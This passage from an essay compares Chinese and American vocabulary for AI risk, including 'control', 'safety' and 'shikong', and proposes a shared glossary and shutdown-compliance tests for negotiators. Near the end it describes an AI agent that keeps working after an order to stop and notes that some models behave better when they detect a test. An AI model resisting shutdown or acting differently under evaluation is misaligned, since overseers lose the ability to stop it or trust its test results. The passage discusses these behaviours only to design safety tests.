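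Censorship in China seems to affect which dangers people can discuss more than whether they can discuss danger at all. There is evidence that political control makes public statements rosier than private ones and keeps awkward risks out of the media. Censors removed posts about car crashes, for example. But Xi himself speaks of loss of control, a state institute published the surveys in which optimism fell, and regulators approved a film about a computer that abandons humanity. Rebellious machines are a fairly safe subject, while taxi drivers' anger is a riskier one because it might lead to strikes.

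Tradition most plausibly explains the wish to feel connected to machines, and upheaval the rush to adopt them. Censorship explains the silence about particular accidents and protests, which the other two do not. Taiwan would be a good place to test these explanations because it shares much of the mainland's literary tradition and also grew fast, but has a free press. If Taiwanese people and newspapers were as hopeful about AI as those on the mainland, censorship would be a poor explanation for the difference with America. If they were as worried as Americans, tradition and growth would both look like weaker explanations.

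### Shared words and shared aims

Whatever causes these differences, negotiators have to deal with them when choosing their words. "Control" is nearly as ambiguous in English as *kekong* (可控, "controllable") is in Chinese. Amodei wants to avoid losing control of AI and to keep export controls on chips. Chinese uses 失控 for the loss of control and 管制 for the export controls, and the two terms have no character in common. An American who says that both countries believe in control may mean the ability to shut AI down, while a Chinese listener may think of export controls on chips.

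"Safety" has become a political word in English. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the second Trump administration avoids it, and quote Vice-President JD Vance's remark that "hand-wringing about safety" will not win the future. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. American officials may therefore respond better if a translator renders *anquan* (安全) as "security", but they may then expect a discussion about hacking.

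The two countries can also agree that something is dangerous and still test for different things. Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of chemical weapons. In a 2024 Chinese benchmark, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, listed hazardous chemicals under illegal content, with gambling and pornography. Biden's order focused on how much AI adds to what a weapon-maker could already find on the internet. A model that recites a dangerous recipe found in every university library would fail a test for forbidden content but might pass a test of how much it helps an attacker. A model that corrects an attacker's mistakes without mentioning any banned substance could pass the first test and fail the second.

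The disagreement over "cooperation" is about more than language. According to Xinhua, the foreign ministry responded to Amodei by calling for "open and inclusive development" of AI. A contributor to DigiChina points out that a Chinese initiative on governing AI agents, released around the time of Xi's Shanghai speech, has a section on "respecting diverse governance models". Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while limiting China's computing power. In the report by Castillo and Chan, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American non-profit, asked what such cooperation would look like from Beijing.

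In other cases, Chinese and English-language sources use different words for a shared aim. Amodei writes of "pacing" AI so that risk prevention has time to keep up. Zhou Bowen's 45-degree law and Xi's remark in Shanghai about loss of control also call for safety to keep pace with capability. But Amodei would slow AI down to allow this, while Xi asked only for faster work on safety measures.

Xi did not use the word "alignment" in Shanghai, but China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration at an AI summit in Britain in 2023. The declaration, as quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". An American who wants to discuss alignment could therefore begin with wording that Beijing has already accepted.

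### A glossary and a test

An agreed glossary would be an easy way to reduce misunderstanding. Negotiators could start with the two meanings of *shikong* that Tsinghua scholars have separated: a system that misbehaves, and people's inability to manage it. They could number these meanings and put the number after the word whenever they use it. Each side could keep its own term, and a Chinese official talking about crowds and rumours would have to use a different term.

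The glossary should also cover English words that Chinese readers may confuse. Fudan University describes an Anthropic report as a proposal to "pause frontier AI development", with strict limitations, but Amodei rejects a pause and says pacing does not mean stopping training. Either the company's position changed or the summary was too strong. Either way, separate entries for "pause", "slow down" and "pace" would help.

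Definitions can't remove conflicts of interest, and diplomats sometimes prefer vague words because both sides can sign a text that uses them. If a glossary showed that two governments meant different things by "human control", they might lose an agreement that had seemed possible. Washington and Beijing also failed in September to use the same name for the technology, which suggests they would struggle to agree on a list of fifty terms.

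Where a word causes too much trouble, the two sides could replace it with a test. For example, laboratories in both countries might give an AI agent a long task, order it to stop at a random moment and repeat this a thousand times. The agreement would define loss of control as the agent continuing to work after the order in more than an agreed number of runs. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend something similar for the most serious dangers, with governments agreeing first on which subjects to test and then on critical thresholds. They prefer to leave ordinary product safety to international standards bodies, which can avoid most national security disputes.

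The same threshold can serve different purposes. Biden's order required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. China's draft export controls of October 2026 use the same number to mark technology that companies may not freely send abroad. Negotiators would therefore have to agree on both the score and what happens after a model fails. They would also need to change the tests often, because some models behave better when they detect a test. Testing whether a model stops when told would miss Chen Yixin's main worry, because a model that passes could still make a deepfake on request and throw a city into disorder.
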